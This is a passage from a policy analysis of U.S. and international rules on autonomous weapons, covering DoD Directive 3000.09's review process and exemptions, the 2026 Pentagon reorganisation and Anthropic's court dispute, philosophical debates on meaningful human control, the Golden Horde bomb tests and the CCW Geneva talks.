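Removing the 2012 sentence on lost communications has less practical effect than it appears to. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed is an autonomous weapon system in that mode, and since 2023 a weapon with any intended mode of that kind does not count as semi-autonomous. Its developers would have to seek approval from senior officials, as they would have under the 2012 text. But engineers have lost a plain instruction that they could test by cutting the link and checking whether the drone attacked something nobody had chosen. The 2023 wording also covers only intended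 modes, so if a drone picks a new target because of a software fault, only the general duty to keep failures at acceptable levels applies. The department could restore the old sentence with little disadvantage, since officials could still approve exceptions.

### Who must approve, and who need not ask

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before U.S. forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

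At the first review, the officials check the design, including its limits on time and area and how it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check how the weapon performed in realistic tests against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers review the weapon both times. If its algorithms, mission, environment or set of targets later change substantially, it has to go through the process again. For example, a drone approved for attacking radars in a desert would need new approval if the Army wanted to use it against trucks in a town. Scharre considers this requirement one of the most consequential additions of 2023.

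According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had seen the review as a de facto barrier to developing such weapons at all. To correct that impression, the 2023 rewrite included a flowchart and set up a working group to advise developers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023), which called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, noted that as of 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through it. The services may have avoided the process or had nothing to submit, or the results may have been secret. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that there were no reports of American forces fielding a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied that they had.

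In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 version, all three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of the officials involved can request it. The waiver clause no longer excludes legal review, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry one out.

Some weapons are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. These weapons may select only objects as targets, not people, and an operator must supervise them. They must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgement.

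In 2012 this exemption covered only weapons at the base or on board the vehicle they were protecting. Scharre explains that this let people nearby shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also allows "networked" defence, where the weapon is somewhere else. A new exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. Scharre finds it interesting that this exemption isn't limited to fast or massed attacks. The exemption is also odd because the usual justification for letting a weapon fire by itself is that people will die if it waits, and these vehicles and ships have no one aboard.

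The supervision requirement is difficult to meet in the cases for which the exemption exists. Under the directive's definition, an operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun opens fire within four seconds, the operator usually cannot stop the first mistaken engagement, only a second. That may be acceptable if the first destroys a stray target drone. If it destroys an airliner, the damage is already unacceptable, and on a strict reading the gun was never properly supervised. A ban on selecting people as targets also does not protect people inside objects, including aircraft. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down with two men aboard would count as an object.

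### One interceptor and one long-range drone

The same system can require different approvals for different uses. In a hypothetical example, small interceptor drones guard an American base. Radar detects 25 attack drones 6 km away, flying at 50 metres per second, and the defenders must stop them at least 1 km out. That leaves 100 seconds, or four per attacker, before subtracting the interceptors' flight time, which is too little for anyone to study and approve every shot. The system fits the exemption if an operator can halt it.

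If a single drone approached at that speed, the crew would have up to 100 seconds to look at it. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and it does not require the crew to go back to approving each shot when an attack is slow enough. Requiring crews to do so when they have time would weaken the defence very little.

If the Army sent the same interceptors 50 km forward to hunt enemy reconnaissance drones, the interceptors would need senior approval because they would no longer be used for local defense against an attack. They would need it even though the airframe, the software and the type of target had not changed. They would also need approval to attack the enemy's drone pilots, because the targets would be people.

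The directive's classification of a long-range attack drone depends on what the operator has selected. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets and, by some accounts, carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator made the final decision to attack. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It would need that review if the Army also intended it to have a mode that attacks without an operator's decision, however rarely crews switched that mode on.

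| Task | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Interceptor stops a mass attack on a base with people in it, under supervision | No |
| Same interceptor protects an uncrewed ship, under supervision | No |
| Same interceptor hunts enemy drones 50 km away, choosing them itself | Yes |
| Long-range drone attacks a truck that its operator selected | No |
| Same drone attacks any fuel truck it finds in a valley | Yes |
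| Same drone only jams enemy radars it finds in the valley | No |

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the drone choose among its tanks. The 2023 text clarifies that a general class, such as one model of tank, is too broad. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document because it directly concerns what makes a weapon autonomous.

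Just Security tests the definition with a difficult case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance finds it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. May the drones look for them one by one? At 30 km/h, each tank could be up to 10 km away, anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. There is little reason to think that a tank found in so large an area belonged to the original formation. The commander has in effect approved any tank in the area, which is a target category, so the swarm should count as autonomous. The department could settle such cases by making a selection expire after a few minutes unless the drones have kept the formation in view.

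Letting a weapon's purpose determine its oversight makes sense when waiting would get people killed. If a long-range drone holds its fire, usually only a target is lost, and three officials can review the drone months in advance. But the exemption for defensive weapons exists more because they are needed than because they are safe. Patriot's automatic mode could qualify for it when protecting a base, and automatic air defence has a worse public record of killing friendly forces than anything the U.S. military has used for autonomous attack. Time pressure during an attack does not justify exempting defensive weapons from review, because the review would take place years earlier and would not delay their fire.

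### A directive under revision

In 2026 the Pentagon was reorganising itself to buy and use autonomous weapons much faster. Around the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to CSIS, the 2027 budget request for the group that might grow into the command was about $54 billion, compared with $225 million when the Pentagon set up the group in late 2025.

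Hegseth also wanted quicker approval for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy process of buying and fielding them. These changes don't abolish the directive's requirements, but an organisation that buys hundreds of times as much will send many more weapons to the same few reviewers, or try harder to fit them under an exemption.

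The directive is due for revision. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department, now calling itself the Department of War, until 3 September (90 days) to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The department's *DoW Directives*, an official list with entries up to June 2026, still showed the January 2023 text unchanged. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be relied on, though parts of it may already be out of date.

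The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This could include live intervention, but the definition doesn't set a time for it. EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights while pushing agencies to adopt AI faster in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). An annual review could keep the rules closer to the technology, but it could also mean that officials approve a weapon's development under one set of rules and its fielding, several years later, under a very different set.

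Most of the public argument about the revision concerned definitions. CSIS proposed extending "autonomous weapon system" to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs at a headquarters and sends orders to ordinary drones. This would close a gap, because an ordinary drone that takes orders from a targeting program elsewhere is no safer than one that carries the program on board. CSIS would also apply the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a death. That could include a system like Maven, which recommended the site of the school in Minab but left the decision to a person. The broader definition would cover the software most involved in recent American strikes, but it might also cover so much else that reviewers couldn't examine any of it closely.

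Annett and Giordano (2025) want a stricter rule in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They would give software freedom to gather and sort intelligence but require immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designates or engages a target. They accept that this takes time and argue that the delay allows better discernment. They may well be right about a long-range drone. But the operator at the base under attack by 25 drones would have at most four seconds to assess each one, and their proposal has no exception for that case.

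### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances in February 2026 that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

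Anthropic argued publicly that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but it did not reject such weapons permanently. The government argued in court that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will still work during the operation and that nobody outside the chain of command has changed it.

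Two courts reached different results on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. The designations rested on different laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

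Neither ruling settles whether a supplier ought to set such limits. The obvious objection to them is missile defence. A ship's captain with 12 seconds to stop a missile has no time to ask a software company whether this use is allowed, and a ban on all autonomous weapons would, if taken literally, cover the ship's gun. But the Phalanx gun has worked since 1980 without a language model, so the need for speed does not show that the military needs one to choose targets. If a general-purpose model did help with missile defence, the contract could exempt that use in advance. The exemption could borrow the directive's wording on supervised weapons used for local defence against objects, not people.

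A supplier's limits come closest to oversight when the buyer knows them before signing. They then work like other forms of advance control, and a commander can plan around them or buy something else. A company that could switch off a model during a battle would be interfering with command. It would probably know less about the situation than the officers it was overruling, and it would not be accountable for soldiers who died as a result. To prevent such interference, the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. A contractual promise about permitted uses does not give the supplier this power, though a company that also runs the model on its own servers may have it.

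CSIS wants the government to own the software that directs autonomous forces, partly so that a company chief executive's decisions can't affect it. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, but the government's own limits are easy to change. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive every year, a deputy secretary can waive its reviews, and the public may never hear of a review or a waiver. A contract with a supplier at least requires the supplier's consent before the terms change. It is still a weak safeguard, because another supplier may accept the work without conditions, and a company would probably not find out what the military did with its model on a secret mission.

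## Proposals to set the limits before launch

Directive 3000.09 relies mostly on decisions people make before launching a weapon, such as where it may search and for how long. Philosophers disagree about whether such decisions amount to control, since nobody can stop the attack once the weapon is out of contact. They mostly argue about "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 (Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). Moyes wanted the British government to require such control "over individual attacks". If that means a person must be able to influence every strike, a weapon out of contact does not meet the requirement, however carefully its owners prepared the launch.

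Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most definitions share. Operators need enough training and information to make informed decisions. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and someone must be accountable for it from design to disposal. Supporters of advance control accept nearly all of this but would drop the requirement that operators be able to intervene during the attack.

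*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives illustrative weights to a similar list: 0.30 for being able to override the weapon in real time, 0.25 each for understanding it and predicting it, and 0.10 each for having time to intervene and being able to audit it afterwards. If these are added together, a state that fully understands, predicts and audits a weapon it cannot stop scores 0.60, while a state that can audit its weapon and override it in time, but neither understands nor predicts it, scores 0.50. The paper found no published survey on which to base the weights, so this ranking proves little. But anyone who adds scores this way accepts that good preparation can make up for being unable to stop the weapon.

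### Why control might not need a live link

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that preparation before launch can give people enough control. Like Schraagen, Wood objects that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out ships' automatic guns. It could also rule out a shell that scatters several warheads, because the crew cannot foresee what each will hit. Long-range artillery and anti-tank mines also hit things that nobody is watching. Wood therefore calls the strict reading of meaningful human control a ban in disguise. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, notes that the U.S. military already has munitions that complete an attack on their own after a person fires them.

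This is a good argument against the strict reading, but armies may use a weapon that they don't control well. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because nobody controls who steps on them.

Wood would instead tie every launch to a specific human decision and limit what can happen afterwards. The simplest limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down an apartment block, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also restrict the place and time of the attack. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but may mistake bulldozers and farm machinery for tanks. Its commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still in the fields.

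The last set of limits restricts what the weapon counts as a target. Its users can load markings that it must never attack, or require several sensors to agree. Suppose that the radar mistakes a bulldozer for a tank 30 per cent of the time and a camera does so 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the error rate to 3 per cent. But if each recognises 90 per cent of real tanks, together they recognise only 81 per cent, so the weapon misses more real tanks. If the camera mistakes only bulldozers that the radar also mistakes, the error rate is 10 per cent, the same as for the camera alone. Sensors can share an error, as they did near Karbala, where two Patriot radars both reported a missile that did not exist.

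Two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, set a higher standard. They require that a system respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the circumstances, and that its actions be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding of those actions. They conclude that autonomous weapons do not meet this standard because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

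Wood replies with the example of a thermostat. Someone sets an office to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes this temperature dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason to change the temperature, but Wood holds that the person still controls it and has used it carelessly, even if nobody can change the setting after early morning. Similarly, Wood thinks that what matters for a weapon is who writes the rules it follows (the "policy loop"), not who carries them out when it fires (the "firing loop"). *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of the concept, also holds that people can remain responsible without constant operational control.

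The thermostat shows that people can control things that don't understand their reasons, but it is less clear what makes this control meaningful. Wood says that somebody who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using it with gross negligence. Elsewhere, Wood requires users to know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The second standard is more useful because almost any launch would meet the first, so people in a nearby village would learn very little from being told that a weapon is under control.

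### What Wood's argument assumes

The argument applies only to competent users who act in good faith, and to weapons that do not keep learning after launch. A weapon that changed its own behaviour in the field could make its users' predictions worthless. Wood also wants narrow limits on time and area, and expects more extensive precautions as the gap between launch and impact grows. The paper does not argue for using such weapons in general, since other legal or moral objections may still apply.

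These proposals assume that commanders will act in good faith. That is a large assumption, because preset limits can also direct a weapon at civilians, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia. Wood answers that if we assume bad faith, no rule will matter and discussing control is pointless. But inspections and tamper-proof logs exist because people don't fully trust one another, and they could show whether a commander had set the limits honestly.

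Wood also distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which people hand over their will. If a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that does so, the weapon extends the commander's will, even if it hits a bulldozer, provided the commander understood the risk. Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

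Software that recommends targets can have the opposite effect, because the officer sees its recommendation first and is influenced by it. An officer who simply defers to the software is no longer deciding, even if no missile can be launched without the officer's approval. On this view, somebody who approves every strike can have less control than somebody who launches a drone that cannot be recalled. This fits the officers' accounts of using Lavender. Wood accepts that better design and training can keep officers from deferring to such software, so the distinction depends on how people use a system as well as on the kind of system.

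### Commanding the mission instead of the machine

Devitt (2023) introduced the term "meaningful human command" in a chapter of that name. She proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for systems that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The model comes from hospitals, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide.

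The commander would first rehearse the mission in a simulation run at human speed, which would slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, or speed up a submarine's long surveillance voyage. Experts would explain the likely results, and a commander who received only selected facts could not validly authorise the mission. The directive would also have to address inaction, including whether a covert vessel that comes across a stranded ship should reveal its position to help.

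Devitt admits that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and will not depart from its instructions. But that does not solve the problem of unexpected changes in the world. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a directive when an illness takes an unforeseen turn, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. A patient's directive also governs their own body, whereas a weapon's instructions affect people near the target who never agreed to them.

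Hepworth and colleagues keep the term but base it on mission command. They think it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then restrict them so tightly that a person can supervise every move.

Applying mission command to machines would require considerable preparation. Engineers would have to turn the commander's intent into something a machine can process, including who may decide what. Testers would certify the machine's range of behaviour, and commanders would train with it until they knew its weaknesses. Before a mission, the machine would offer several plans with estimates of time, risk of detection and chance of breakdown. The commander would choose one, and the machine would repeat the orders back. It would report when it approached a limit, and its records would let others check its decisions afterwards.

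Much of this depends on communication, which Hepworth and colleagues stress by naming it three times in a single requirement. Yet one of their main reasons for preferring command to control is that communication fails in war. Communicating mostly before departure helps, but if something unexpected happens later, the problem is the same as with Devitt's directive.

Hepworth and colleagues also differ from Wood about prediction. Wood's limits give people control by ruling out most of what a weapon could do. Hepworth and colleagues think it may be impossible to predict every action, so they want to shape how the machine chooses. The machine could even divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. In their evacuation story, the vehicle exceeded the commander's limit on delay when its message failed to get through. If a weapon could also exceed its limits when it lost contact,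 nobody would be able to correct a mistake. A safer rule would let an armed machine attack less than its orders allowed, but never more.

### Golden Horde, 2020 and 2021

The U.S. Air Force has tested preset rules on real bombs. In its Golden Horde programme, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided bomb, with radios, processors and seekers that detect GPS jammers. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* compares the method to an American football playbook. Planners give the bombs a set of "plays", which are set ways for the group to behave under particular conditions. They also load rules of engagement that specify which actions the bombs may take and what to do if they find no acceptable option. These rules could, for example, keep the bombs away from a restricted area.

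AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because a person selects their targets or target groups during planning. The bombs then have some freedom to divide these targets among themselves.

*AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (AFRL, 2021) describes the first test, on 15 December 2020, in which an F-16 released two of the bombs. They began communicating with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the highest priority under their rules, so they identified two higher-priority targets instead. But the bombs had the wrong software load, so the new guidance commands never reached their navigation systems and they hit a failsafe location.

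AFRL's lead investigator was "very pleased", while Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called the result only a partial success. The fallback did work, since the bombs landed at a place people had chosen. Somebody has to choose such a place because a falling bomb cannot wait or return to base. That is easy on a test range, but in a war civilians could be sheltering there by the time the bomb arrives.

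The cause of the failure is more worrying for control through limits set before launch. The bombs chose their targets correctly under their rules, but a mistake in preparing the software stopped them from acting on that choice. A similar mistake could affect the rules or the fallback coordinates. Commanders who rely on preset limits therefore have to check both the limits they intended to set and those loaded on the weapon.

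Engineers fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included the weapon's hardware. They flew a second test with four bombs on 19 February 2021 (AFRL, 2021). This time the bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

The third test, on 25 May, was the most relevant to live intervention. Two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands in New Mexico, and a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. Two bombs then made a synchronised attack on a single location, and two others hit separate targets, according to AFRL (2021). AFRL's programme manager called the link to the wider command network a key capability. The programme was built around preset plays, but the Air Force still wanted to be able to change the target after launch.

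AFRL had already cancelled planned flights with decoys and moved the work towards simulation. In June 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Small Diameter Bombs* reported that the Air Force was not ready to turn the technology into a full programme. According to The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun*, its longer-term aim was an autonomous swarm of several types of munition.

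The tests are decent evidence that bombs can coordinate within preset rules, but much weaker evidence that such rules would protect civilians, because AFRL's accounts describe no object that the bombs had to recognise and spare. The bombs left the jammer alone only because other targets had higher priority.

### Schwarz's objection

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people can control AI weapons in a morally meaningful way. She describes people, sensors and software as parts of one system, in which the machine influences what people notice and which actions seem reasonable to them, and she rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool. If she is right, Wood cannot assume that a commander first forms an intention and then uses a weapon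 to extend it.

Schwarz takes her conditions for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People must understand themselves as morally responsible, know enough to foresee what might happen, and reach their decisions by a process that is their own. She argues that AI weapons make all three conditions harder to meet.

Speed is part of the trouble, because people under pressure fall back on quick, automatic judgements, which tend to ignore doubt and missing evidence. A system that keeps predicting the enemy's next move also creates pressure to act on its predictions. Schwarz is mainly concerned with operators, but planners can face the same pressure. If enemy units move every hour and software proposes a new search area each time, planners may approve each area's limits as hastily as they would have approved targets.

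Opacity makes it difficult to know what those limits mean. Schwarz cites a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. If a weapon's software recognises tanks by some feature that tractors share, an officer's instruction to attack only tanks does not exclude tractors. Frequent software updates can also make the officer's experience out of date. Schwarz points out that an operator may know a human commander's training and prejudices well enough to challenge a questionable order, but few operators could know a neural network that well.

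Software can also influence a decision by filtering what people consider. One U.S. Army programme was meant to give a tank crew a list of "objects of interest" before they made any decision. Schwarz argues that such systems leave out whatever can't be represented as data, including many of the relationships that make a situation morally complicated. People also tend to see intentions in machines they don't understand. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant, seemingly out of affection but actually because a quirk in its programming makes it favour a familiar beacon. Schwarz fears that soldiers who defer to machines for long enough will lose the skill of making moral decisions themselves.

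The objection is weakest for simple weapons and slow planning. Navy officers could take their time deciding where to lay a CAPTOR mine, and the mine attacked only submarines. The objection is much stronger when software helps write the plan. If a program proposes the valley, the hour and the type of target, and a tired officer accepts all three, the weapon follows the plan but the officer has decided very little. Wood's own worry about recommendation software applies here even before launch.

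Evidence on how much this happens is mixed, because the cadets in Tossell and colleagues' experiment followed a human adviser about as often as a robot.

According to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu argued the opposite at a panel in March 2025. He said that if a machine applies the laws of war with fewer errors than people do, refusing to delegate to it becomes unethical. Schwarz replied that current systems were not good enough for lethal uses, and that the tension between speed and control would not go away. Better accuracy wouldn't answer her worry about moral skill. But if a weapon did kill fewer civilians, rejecting it to keep soldiers practised in moral judgement would be hard to justify to the people who would die as a result. Dear would have difficulty showing that a weapon kills fewer civilians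 outside the situations in which it was tested.

### Tractors on the road at night

Wood's anti-tank weapon is a good test for both sides. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends it into a valley for 40 minutes after checking that farmers there stay home at night. It soon destroys a tank, and the explosion frightens families in a nearby village into leaving on tractors and trailers. The weapon cannot distinguish these vehicles from tanks, and the communications link is down.

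Wood would say that the commander still controls the weapon and answers for the choice to use it. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, as Wood points out, and nobody can control every outcome. But a longer flight leaves more time for such changes. If tractors enter the valley at random, then

chance of at least one tractor = 1 − e<sup>−(search time ÷ average time between tractors)</sup>

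If one tractor arrives every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving is about 0.003 per cent in a second, 6 per cent in 40 minutes and 63 per cent in ten hours. These figures are too low for the valley because the average comes from quiet nights, and the night was no longer quiet after the weapon's first attack. Planners have to consider how people will react to an attack as well as where they usually are.

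Telling the machine to destroy the tanks and spare the villagers would not help much if it had no sensor that could detect a family on a trailer. With a good camera and suitable software, it might use its initiative to hold fire, but without firm limits the same initiative might lead it to chase a retreating tank into the village.

Schwarz warns that AI interprets the present through data about the past, which is a good explanation of what went wrong. But her objection also counts against relying on a live operator, who might see the tractors already labelled as armoured vehicles and have only seconds to disagree. That worry is probably too pessimistic in this case, because a trailer full of families is easy to recognise in a clear picture, and an operator with a working link would have a real chance to save them.

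A message to the weapon could provide that chance when the link works. The ground station redirected the bombs in a similar way in the third Golden Horde test, though AFRL did not report testing an order to abort. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute proposes more generally that systems should not take high-stakes actions without the required authorisation.

If the commander expects to lose the link, a limit on the number of attacks may matter more than a time limit. A weapon that had to stop after destroying one tank would have spared the tractors, because they set out only after the first explosion. Other tanks in the valley would also have survived, and the commander would have had to look at the valley again before sending another weapon.

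## The Geneva talks on control and human judgement, 2024 to 2026

In December 2025, draft international rules on autonomous weapons included a limit on the number of attacks. By September 2026, after more than a decade of discussions among governments in Geneva, the chair of the talks was proposing to leave it out. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, considers human control important, but delegates could not agree on whether control includes being able to intervene after launch.

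The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in five protocols on particular subjects, such as incendiary weapons and mines. Its members last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. The newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

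The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that this gives any one of them an effective veto. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2016 set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every member state. The group's latest mandate, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or just a declaration, so opponents of a treaty could take part without conceding anything.

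The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. He kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it.

### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand, so the description fits the Harpy, the CAPTOR mine and the Phalanx gun.

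The draft prohibits the use of such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures including these:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
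- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the attack.
- People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures matter more than the phrase they explain. At the 2025 session, the campaign group Article 36 called phrases like "human judgment and control" "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Most of the measures are forms of advance control. Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft sets no maximum area or duration.

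### What "and/or" concedes

Only the measure on deactivation directly concerns stopping a weapon after launch, and its "and/or" wording lets a state choose how to meet it.

| Drone | Meets the measure? | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Crew can recall it by radio, but it has no timer | Arguably | It may keep attacking |
| It has no radio, but shuts down after 40 minutes | Yes | Nothing changes, since nobody could recall it anyway |
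| Crew can recall it, and it shuts down after 40 minutes | Yes | It can attack until the timer runs out |
| It has neither | No | Nobody can stop it |

As the drone with no radio shows, the main concession is that a state can comply even if nobody can stop the attack. The 1907 rules on drifting mines relied on a similar built-in mechanism, but required it to work within an hour. In the 2025 draft, the words "in a timely manner" apply to deactivation by people, not by the mechanism. A weapon that switched itself off after six months would therefore satisfy this measure as written, though the separate limit on duration ought to rule it out.

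The drone without a timer seems more worrying in practice than on paper, because its off switch fails under jamming, when a commander is most likely to need a timer instead. A strict lawyer could argue that a state has not ensured timely deactivation if an enemy can prevent it.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would go too far. It would rule out most weapons that work beyond radio contact, and it would require a timer even on a ship's gun, which the crew can switch off by hand. The drafters could instead have required a built-in mechanism for any weapon that might lose contact, and an off switch wherever a communications link is available.

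### Ireland's sentence

The chair issued a revised text in June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August, as he told delegates at the opening of the final session on 31 August. The same measure therefore has different paragraph numbers in different versions.

He suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and adding that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the debate on these changes on the afternoon of 1 September.

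Delegates disagreed about the word order. Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan's delegate objected that if only the judgement is called "human", a reader might think a machine could control itself.

That morning Ireland had proposed a stronger version. It stated that constant direct control was not necessary, but people would have to make the required judgements and keep the "capacity to give effect" to them "throughout the operation of the system". Panama's delegate supported the proposal and argued that human control is also needed to decide who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

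Singapore's delegate spoke next and thought the Irish wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. The delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully".

Norway's delegate replied that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. In Norway's view, a judgement made before activation may be enough, but not always, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians. Norway wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change.

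Norway's answer works for Singapore's example. A captain decides whether to switch on a ship's gun and what limits to set, and can switch it off if an airliner's route changes. Nobody has to make a new judgement in the four seconds before it fires. A drone that searches a valley for six hours without a link is different, because villagers may move into the valley and the drone's commander could not respond.

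But the commander might never learn about the villagers. The 1977 protocol requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and neither can become apparent if nobody is watching. An army could avoid some duties to reassess by removing the camera link, unless the duty of constant care also limits how long a commander may go without looking. Norway's wording would have been stronger with such a limit.

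Finland's delegate made a different objection, that all weapons have a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack. Finland therefore wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system". The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort at any point of its authorised operation. This is an advantage over a shell only if the software recognises the reason to abort. A drone programmed to turn away from ambulances might save one, but it would not turn away because of a ceasefire it could not detect.

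### Care, capacity and indirect control

Israel's delegate had "serious concerns" about the Irish proposal and also opposed the chair's milder wording, because that wording could require a human determination for each use. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. It therefore wanted the text to specify the lawful outcome and leave open how armed forces reach it.

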